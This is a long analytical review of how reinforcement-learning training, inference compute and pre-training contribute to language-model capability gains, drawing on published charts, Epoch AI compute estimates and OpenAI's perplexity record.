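New tasks only help if the model sometimes solves them, because RL works by reinforcing successful attempts. Cheng and colleagues studied this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In maths, RL usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the model became more reliable over a narrower range of problems. On BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, RL raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

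The paper also sorts the models' solutions by strategy. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts is a small sample, so the base model may already have used many of these strategies, but rarely. Making a rare strategy common is still useful to someone who needs the answer on the first try.

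### The supply of training tasks

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write code, browse the web and use software tools. Two of their training runs used the same number of tokens and FLOP but spread them differently over environments (the software an agent works in), tasks and repeated attempts. The success rates differed by 14 percentage points, a gap that a curve of performance against compute alone can't explain.

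They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and fitted a power law with a floor to each kind of data. In the maths and coding experiments, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the loss above the floor, compared with 16% for doubling the tasks and 7% for doubling the attempts at each task. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject they tried, though they don't expect the exact values to carry over. Extra tasks added almost nothing when there were few environments.

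This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that reusing problems is nearly as good as having new ones. The number of tasks may partly explain the difference, because He and colleagues also found that once they had about 10,000 tasks, doubling the number changed the success rate by less than 2 points. Tan and colleagues also tested on problems much like the training ones, whereas some of He's tests used code repositories and apps that the agents had never seen. Those tests are closer to the situation of an agent that has to work in an unfamiliar company's software.

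Other studies also found that variety in training helps, up to a point. *Agent-World* (2026) raised the number of training environments from 0 to almost 2,000, and the average score on four tool-use benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues trained 849 models at Apple on different mixtures of synthetic tasks. As the budget grew, new tools and databases became more valuable than additional tasks with the same tools. A formula that took the mixture into account predicted the largest runs with an average error of 0.03 on a normalised score, compared with 0.17 for a formula that counted only tasks.

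Szot and colleagues trained their models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, because running RL for every mixture would have cost too much. The study is therefore evidence about tasks, not about RL compute. It does show how easily AI can now produce tasks. A language model wrote 64 apps with more than 10,000 functions in total, along with 458,752 tasks and the programs that check the results. But the researchers discarded any task that the stronger model failed four times in a row. The remaining tasks are mainly ones that an existing model can already do, so they are more useful for helping a small model catch up than for improving the best models.

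He et al. estimate that performance begins to deteriorate when a developer uses more than about 3.4 synthetic tasks per real task, or about 9.4 synthetic environments per real environment. Mechanize argues in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that bringing RL up to the scale of pre-training will take far more automatically scored environments and new ways of building them, since building them all by hand would be as impractical as writing a pre-training corpus by hand.

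### Gains beyond checkable tasks

A program can score all of the tasks above, but it can't score much of the work people are paid to do. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel argues that reinforcement learning also needs tasks to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel on identical copies of the same situation. His example is computer use, where agents have improved more slowly than at coding even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop. Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, whereas a thousand coding agents can each work on their own copy of a repository.

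Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), had made a similar point that an environment must allow fresh starts and many attempts, as well as provide a reward. Writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord argued that training needs so many attempts because the model learns little from each one.

Developers can build copies of shops and email programs for training, and Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can write good copies. He sees no similar way to train models to start a business, win a court case or run an election campaign. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered, even though the result is easy to check. The model would have to learn from a few slow and messy experiences, which current training methods do badly.

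The usual reply is that models won't need to practise everything. In a February 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared RL with early pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to manage tasks it hadn't been trained for. Amodei expects the same from RL as developers move from maths competitions to a wide range of tasks. Patel himself sets out another argument for this side. Slow learning in training matters little when billions of sessions benefit from the result, and a model with a long enough context window (the text it can take into account at once) might pick up a job within a single session, the way a new employee does.

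In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi mostly agrees with Amodei. Zvi thinks training needs a way to check results, but that the resulting skills often carry over to other tasks, though less well. He also thinks many jobs that a program can't score as a whole consist largely of parts that it can. Amodei has doubts about the rest, and Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes him as unsure about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

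The experiments partly support each side. Training on maths alone transfers poorly to other tasks. Tan and colleagues found only marginal gains in code and science, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In Cheng's experiments, a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on identical maths problems, and their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Broader training transfers better. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 synthetic coding problems of four kinds with 25,000 real ones from programming contests. The smaller but more varied set led to better results on maths benchmarks, which were not part of the training.

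That favours Amodei's view of breadth, but all these tests had an automatic score. They show that skills can carry over from some checkable tasks to others, but they don't show that skills would carry over to an election campaign. Patel also doubts that practice on short tasks prepares a model for long ones. His evidence is a remark by Amodei that models may do worse when users give them longer texts than they saw in training. Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

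Patel has since become much more optimistic about the pace of progress. In *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, Buntz quotes him in November 2026 as expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports his prediction that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field. The first forecast fits his argument about practice, because much of AI research happens on computers, where a developer can run many experiments at once. The second is harder to reconcile with that argument, unless AIs that match the best researchers find training methods that need far fewer attempts.

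## Developers' published curves: training longer versus thinking longer

Outsiders can't run controlled experiments on the leading companies' unreleased training runs, so they rely on the few charts that developers publish, mostly at product launches. Ord's argument that RL compute yields poor returns rests largely on two of these charts, which show the returns to RL training and to inference for the same model.

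### The two charts released with o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with two scatter plots of its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME. The left-hand plot shows accuracy rising with the compute used for RL training, and the right-hand plot shows it rising with the compute o1 uses while answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and unnumbered, and the points in each plot lie close to a straight line.

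A straight line of this kind is weak evidence of good reasoning, as Ord points out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). Researchers ran ordinary models hundreds or thousands of times on each problem, counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, and got similar lines between about 20% and 80% solved. The slope and the height at which the line levels off are more informative.

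Ord compared the slopes. Each compute axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold range, as the tick marks show and a later version of the chart with relative numbers confirms. Over that range, extra inference raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The inference result is fairly typical. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved at almost the same rate on another set of AIME problems, as did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Some other models and benchmarks give flatter lines or level off below 80%.

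Making more attempts at each problem improved o1's score much less per unit of compute than thinking longer did. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. A vote among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

### Why half the slope means squaring the compute

Inference adds about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute and RL adds about 16, which Ord rounds to half as much. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain. Two tenfold steps make 100 and four make 10,000, so the RL multiplier is the square of the inference multiplier:

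| Gain on the AIME | Extra inference compute | Extra RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| 30 points | × 10 | × 100 |
| 60 points | × 100 | × 10,000 |

Ord rounds the first row to a threefold increase in inference for a tenfold increase in RL.

The rounding makes a noticeable difference. Taken literally, a climb from 33% to 66% per hundredfold increase in RL compute implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times more compute, not 10,000. But a straight line can't be exactly right, because scores stop at 0% and 100%. The usual correction is to assume an S-curve on which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant. Going from a third to two thirds raises the odds from 1/2 to 2, a factor of 4, while going from 20% to 80% raises them from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. Since 16 is 4 squared, the second climb takes two hundredfold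 increases, which gives Ord's 10,000 exactly.

So the limits on percentage scores don't undermine his ratio, provided both curves approach 100%. If RL levels off below 80%, as it did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, extra compute in the same run would never reach that score, and the ratio would make RL look better than it is.

### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's launch video for o3 included a longer training curve, covering three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and one more for o3. Over those four steps, accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, an average of 15.5 points per step, which is close to the slope of the original chart. However, OpenAI (2025) attributed o3 to another order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. If o3 also wrote longer answers in the tests behind that curve, some of the gain in the last step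 came from inference.

A better check is to compare the two models at the same number of tokens. If ten times more RL improves results as much as three times more inference, o3 should match o1 with about a third of the tokens. Nobody could test this when OpenAI first showed o3's results, on ARC-AGI-1, because even the lowest-compute o3 setting used more than ten times as much inference as the lowest-compute o1 setting. In the charts from o3's full launch in April 2025, the two models' token ranges overlap, and Ord measured a gap of about three times in inference.

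Ord found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did better than o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, a two- to fivefold reduction. That fits Ord's ratio only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training as o3, and OpenAI hasn't published how much more it had. If GPT-5 had only three times as much, scaling RL would be as effective as scaling inference. If it had 100 times as much, each tenfold increase in RL would be worth less than a doubling of inference. Of the two comparisons, therefore, only the one with o1 tests the ratio.

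Results from programming contests show the same kind of substitution, although they are too rough to give a rate. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. For o1-ioi, OpenAI's engineers built a complex procedure that generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike and chose 50 to submit. o1-ioi scored 213 points this way and 362, just above the gold medal threshold, when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. The more heavily trained o3 scored 396 with about 1,000 candidates per problem, 50 submissions and a very simple selection rule. It had learned to do some of the checking itself, for example by writing a slow but reliable program and comparing its answers with those of a faster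 one. o3 had also trained on newer data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to RL compute.

### How much of the gain came from longer answers

The o1 charts show the effect of scaling up RL that is already under way. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord looked at the earlier step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can think for different lengths of time, and on the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was Sonnet 3.7's starting point.

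For each benchmark, Ord plotted scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis and drew a straight line through the results for Sonnet 3.7. The older model's score was slightly below the line. He took the vertical gap between that score and the line as the gain from RL at a fixed answer length. He attributed the rest of the improvement, along the line to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to longer answers.

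| Benchmark | Gain at the same answer length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. The 92% is probably too high, because the older model scored close to zero on the mock AIME, and a straight line fits poorly at scores that low. Ord also tried S-curves, which gave a larger gain at fixed length, but it was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

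The split helps show who pays for the gain, since a company pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model, but it is a poor guide to what caused the gain. Ord grants that RL taught the model to use long answers productively. If the calculation had instead started by giving the older model 30 times as many tokens without any RL, the model would probably have gained little, as users found when they asked GPT-4 to think for longer. Nearly all of the 34 points on MATH would then have counted as a gain from RL. Most of the improvement required both RL and longer answers.

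Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI studied the same pair of Claude models and credited training and longer thinking about equally. They compared Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking off, and attributed the whole difference to training. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5. On Ord's line for MATH, that extra length accounts for 6 to 9 points, at least as much as the entire gain he attributes to RL at fixed length. The two estimates also use different units, since Ord divides up a gain in percentage points and Epoch divides up an equivalent amount of compute.

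Epoch's main result is an estimate of how much more pre-training compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model. Ho and Berg fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to estimate the compute needed to reach o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pre-training compute to match o1. Estimates for other benchmarks and for the Claude models were also around 10 times, within a range of 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably cost less than 20% more to train than the models they started from, so the algorithmic advance was very large for the money spent on training.

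Epoch's figure includes the benefit of longer answers and fits well with Ord's exchange rates between inference and training. Ord equates 1,000 times more inference with 100 times more training, and at that rate 30 times more tokens are worth about 10 times more training. Ord and Epoch broadly agree about the size of the advance, but Ord puts more weight on the cost of the extra tokens.

Ho and Berg list reasons for caution, including sparse data, possible leaks of test questions into training data, and doubt about which model each reasoning model started from. Reasoning also brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, and there was little sign that it helped with creative writing or guessing where a photo was taken.

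### What the next tenfold increase costs

Even by Ord's estimate, scaling up RL was an efficient use of compute at first, because RL began as a tiny part of training. Each tenfold increase in RL compute gives the same benefit as using about three times more tokens on every query. But the extra compute rises from 9% of the pre-training budget, when RL starts at 1% of it, to nine times that budget once RL uses as much compute as pre-training.

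A developer could instead keep performance fixed and use the extra RL to shorten answers, which would cut inference compute by about 68%. The last column below shows, in multiples of pre-training compute, how much lifetime inference compute the model would have to need at the original answer length for that saving to equal the extra training compute.

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Lifetime inference needed to break even |
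|---|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | × 1.09 | 0.13 |
| 10% → 100% | × 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100% → 1,000% | × 5.5 | 13 |
| 1,000% → 10,000% | × 9.2 | 130 |

If inference uses about as much compute as pre-training, as Reiner Pope roughly estimates, the first step is clearly worth taking and the second roughly breaks even. The third would be worthwhile only for a model that is used far more, or for a developer willing to spend more compute for the extra performance.

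When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that the model's RL compute had caught up with pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He estimated that RL compute across the industry had grown about a millionfold by November 2025, which at most doubled the total cost of training. He thinks another millionfold increase would be worth about as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it would multiply the total cost by around a million. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used to train it with five data centres the size of the one that housed them.

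Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reaches a similar view of the timing through a different argument. Once RL compute catches up with the rest of training, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase then takes about 20 months. If training budgets keep growing that fast, each 20 months of RL scaling would, at Ord's rate, be equivalent to using three times as many tokens.

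### Mixed causes

Ord himself notes that comparisons of public models overstate the gains from RL, because successive models also differ in base model, training tasks and algorithm, and the comparisons credit RL with those improvements too. If o3 was better than o1 partly for other reasons, a tenfold increase in RL improved performance by less than using three times as many tokens would.

The original o1 chart appears to follow a single training run and, if so, largely avoids this problem. However, OpenAI didn't publish how long the answers were at each point. Models usually write longer answers as RL proceeds, so the training curve may include some gains from inference, which would make RL look better than it is. Longer answers also increase the compute needed for each training step, which flattens the curve when the axis shows compute. This way of training does require that extra compute,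 though a developer might be able to reduce it.

A clean way to compare longer training with longer thinking is to test one model at several stages of RL, with several answer lengths at each stage. *T1* (2025) does this for a research model on the 2024 AIME, with token limits from 1,024 to 16,384 and checkpoints at 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the RL steps. The token limits span a factor of 16, but the last checkpoint had only about three times as many steps as the first, which is too narrow a range of training to test a claim about 10,000-fold increases.

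### Turning long answers into training

A more fundamental reply to Ord is that gains from inference needn't keep requiring so much compute per answer. A developer can let a model think for a long time, keep the successful answers and train the next model on them. This is a form of distillation (training one model on another's output). Every later user then benefits from the compute spent on those answers.

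*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model trained without using other companies' models, describes one version in unusual detail. The team repeatedly took answers the model had written during RL, trained a fresh copy of the base model or a newer, better base model on them, and then resumed RL. About a million reasoning traces were enough for the newly trained model to match the one that wrote them. Traces from a range of late checkpoints worked better than traces from the final checkpoint alone, probably because they were more varied.

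This takes little compute. A million traces would total 128 billion tokens even if each ran to the model's limit of 128,000. That is less than a thousandth of the 200 trillion tokens that Pope guessed a leading model generates while in service. Microsoft's team also saved compute by reusing traces that RL had already produced.

But a model that learns from long answers generally learns to write long answers. Microsoft's method carried the benefits of RL over to a new base model, which saved training compute, but it didn't reduce the compute needed for each query. To do that, a developer also has to reward brevity. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta subtracted a penalty for thinking time from the reward during training. On the AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened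 its answers again to reach higher scores. Microsoft used a similar penalty, strongest on easy problems, but removed it in the final stage, when the limit rose to 128,000 tokens.

Distillation and brevity training weaken Ord's claim that the costs of inference scaling are permanent. A given level of performance gets cheaper after it first appears, as it did when GPT-5 outperformed o3 with fewer tokens. His split of the gains describes the first reasoning models at launch and doesn't predict what the same performance will cost a year later. But the best results still tend to require long answers, so users who always want the best available model save much less.

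### Do the 2026 curves fit the ratio?

Ord's estimate of the RL slope comes from one company, OpenAI, and one type of maths test. He argues that other companies can't be getting much better returns, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. This is weak support, since a company with better returns might have done less RL or started with a worse base model.

Microsoft reports that scores in maths, competitive programming and software engineering rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training, over many thousands of steps. Meta reports the same pattern for Muse Spark on its training tasks, both for single attempts and for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. It also reports steady gains on tasks the model hadn't trained on. But 16 attempts are too few to show whether RL narrowed the range of problems the model can solve at all.

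These curves confirm that returns to RL are roughly logarithmic outside OpenAI, over a long stretch of training. They can't confirm or refute the two-to-one ratio, because Meta measures RL in steps rather than FLOP and neither company published a matching inference curve with a compute axis. Steps are a misleading substitute for compute when answers get longer. Microsoft raised the token limit from 8,000 to 128,000 during training, so if average length had grown in proportion, the last steps would have used about 16 times as much compute as the first. A line that is straight when plotted against steps would then flatten if plotted against FLOP.

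Microsoft's longest curve also covers several versions of the base model, because the team switched to better ones along the way. It therefore shows what a company can achieve by improving everything at once, which matters more for forecasting products than the return to RL alone. Training only on problems the model was solving between 10% and 80% of the time also helped keep the line straight, because harder problems replaced those it had mastered.

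### Ord's predictions and the models of 2026

In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected a further tenfold increase in RL to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which gains would no longer come from little extra compute. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. The jump has since happened, as the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are well ahead of GPT-5. It is unclear whether further gains will take much more compute, because the developers haven't published how much RL compute they used.

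Ord also predicted that most further gains from RL would require answers to grow by orders of magnitude, and that costs would grow with them. The evidence is mixed. Microsoft's limit of 128,000 tokens and a Muse Spark mode that runs several agents in parallel both fit the prediction that the best results need more inference. But Meta got the same AIME performance from much shorter answers during a single training run. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so token counts can rise a great deal without an equal rise in cost.

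Ord's most pessimistic suggestion was that the industry might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He assumed that pre-training had stalled, so only inference compute was still worth scaling. Meta's Muse Spark is evidence against that assumption. Meta reports that its new pre-training methods match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. By Ord's own estimates, a tenfold gain in pre-training is worth as much as a thousandfold increase in RL. Llama 4 Maverick may have been an easy model to beat, but Meta also found its methods significantly more efficient than those behind the leading base models available for comparison. If base models keep improving at anything like that rate, RL need not hold back overall progress, even if it is as inefficient as Ord estimates.

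## Records of training compute and of base-model progress

Charts like Microsoft's and Meta's show scores rising with training but don't give the FLOP used. Outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, spending and a few disclosures. These estimates are good enough to show that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, but they are often too rough to show which of two models used more.

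### How outsiders size a training run

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it trained on, researchers can estimate its training compute from the product of the two. OpenAI published neither for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the number of chips and the length of the training run. Satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch thought the run lasted between 90 and 165 days.

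The two low figures give 86 million chip-hours, and the two high ones give 396 million. If the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, training used between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two figures are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, so the range should be somewhat narrower, but the 30% is also a guess, which widens it again.

Epoch's estimates for other OpenAI models are less precise. It estimated between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, and between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ for the video model Sora Turbo. For the extra RL training that produced o1 and its relatives, Epoch assumed between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute, a thirtyfold range for the part of training that matters most in arguments about reasoning models.

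Converting RL compute into money adds further error because the result depends on chip utilisation, for which Denain and Wu give two ranges, 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-R1's estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL would cost about $1.7 million at 20% utilisation and $34 million at 1%. The usual figure of $1 million implies that utilisation was higher than either range.

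### The long trend and the models of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020 (90% interval). This trend covers the models that used the most compute, and the best models have often used much less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of less than 1.6-fold a year, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by about 56 over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the models that used more, but it didn't clearly beat its best rivals.

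The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still held the record in Epoch's data in September 2026. If record training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, a record model released a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company may well have trained a model that large without disclosing it.

The clearest figure for 2026 models comes from an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, on how to slow AI development safely (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's compute, and many with far less. Any exceptions may include Anthropic's largest models. Still,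 a frontier developer evidently released much of its 2026 range with less compute than the long-term trend would suggest.

### How fast RL budgets grew

In May 2025, Epoch AI tried to reconstruct how much compute developers were using for RL and how soon it would catch up with pre-training.

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Compared with pre-training | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% | Published steps and attempts, guessed answer length |
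| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10²³ | under 1% | Published chip-hours, assumed utilisation |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% | Estimate of 2 trillion generated tokens |
| o3 | ten times o1 | unknown | OpenAI's launch chart |

Simple arithmetic supports the R1 figure. DeepSeek's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Each of those parameters takes 2 FLOP to generate a token and 6 FLOP to train on it, so generating and training on 2 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

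The figure for o3 is only a ratio, and it depends on interpretation because OpenAI's presenters didn't say what kind of compute their chart measured. Epoch concluded that it was RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model could hardly have reached that score if the chart measured total training compute.

Epoch converted the ratio into an amount of compute by using R1 as a rough guide to o1, since the two had similar benchmark scores. o1 was probably the larger model, so its RL would have taken more compute. If o1 used about as much RL compute as R1, o3 used around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10²⁶. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for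 huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly towards spending hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Epoch forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of the largest runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to the fourfold annual rate of training compute as a whole. Going from 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Grok 4's training compute takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, or six to ten months at that pace.

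RL caught up sooner at xAI, if the company's launch chart for Grok 4 is accurate, because the chart appeared only two months after the forecast. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also judged in 2025 that RL had almost caught up in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. The commenter argued that the resulting burst of progress would happen only once and would bring the longer trend forward by less than a year.

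No leading developer has published its RL compute for 2026, but the tenfold jumps can't have continued. Another year of such jumps after o3 would have raised RL compute to 1,000 times o3's, or around 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, running at 10% of peak, would need more than a year to do that much computation. That total is also 60 times Kaplan's limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. So Epoch was right that growth would slow. Outsiders can't tell whether RL compute now grows fourfold a year, or more slowly because developers lack good tasks.

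### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. GPT-5 broke this pattern, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Epoch's explanation starts from the low cost of scaling up RL and other post-training. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost only another $4 million, and with the new reasoning methods the cheaper option was at least as useful. Because those methods improved models about as much as ten times more pre-training would, the same $2 million of post-training on a $20 million base model would do as well as the original $202 million run.

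That explains why a smaller run was enough, but OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got a better model. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL on a larger model needs slower and more expensive experiments, and good training tasks take a long time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch gives this less weight because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

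All of this concerns the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so with experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop, because the easy gains from RL would soon run out and OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. GPT-6 has since come out, but OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

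At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to repeat the GPT-4.5 run in two to ten days, at least in principle. But it may not have gone back to larger pre-training runs, because Kaplan's figure shows that a developer can release competitive models in 2026 with less compute than GPT-4.5 probably used. The best public evidence that it did is indirect, and comes from OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text.

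### Perplexity from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measure of base-model quality in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers use the measure to agree on limits not to cross until they could monitor their models better.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't trained on. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

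**log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)**

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average is 1.03, and most of it comes from the one bad prediction. Perplexity is e raised to that average, or 2.8, so the model predicts about as well as if it picked at random among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better.

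OpenAI tests its models on text from its own codebase, where lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Zvi points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was still close to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had done better, at 0.876, but OpenAI built its next flagship on a smaller model. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. Later models scored below 0.8, and Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been posing for over a year.

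Researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the scores. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Progress was very uneven over the period the first line covers, with nearly all of the early improvement coming between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the second line covers less than a year.

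How small these differences really are depends on how much error remains because text is partly unpredictable. No model can get below this floor, and nobody knows how high it is. If it were 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 37% of the avoidable error, and if it were 0.7, the same step would remove 71%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, even if each small gain then brings a larger improvement in ability.

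### Whether the shape is real

Zvi reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI's set of test text is small.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the scores for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score 1.01 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the speed-up in 2026 look larger than it was. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

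The choice of test text could matter more for the recent scores. A base model that trains on a larger share of code will usually predict code better, even if it improves little at anything else. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as an unexciting choice that still brings gains. OpenAI says its code test is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on.

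With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and well below GPT-4.5. Because this result comes from a second company, it is less likely that the scores are purely an artefact, or that OpenAI's newer models do well only because similar internal code leaked into their training data.

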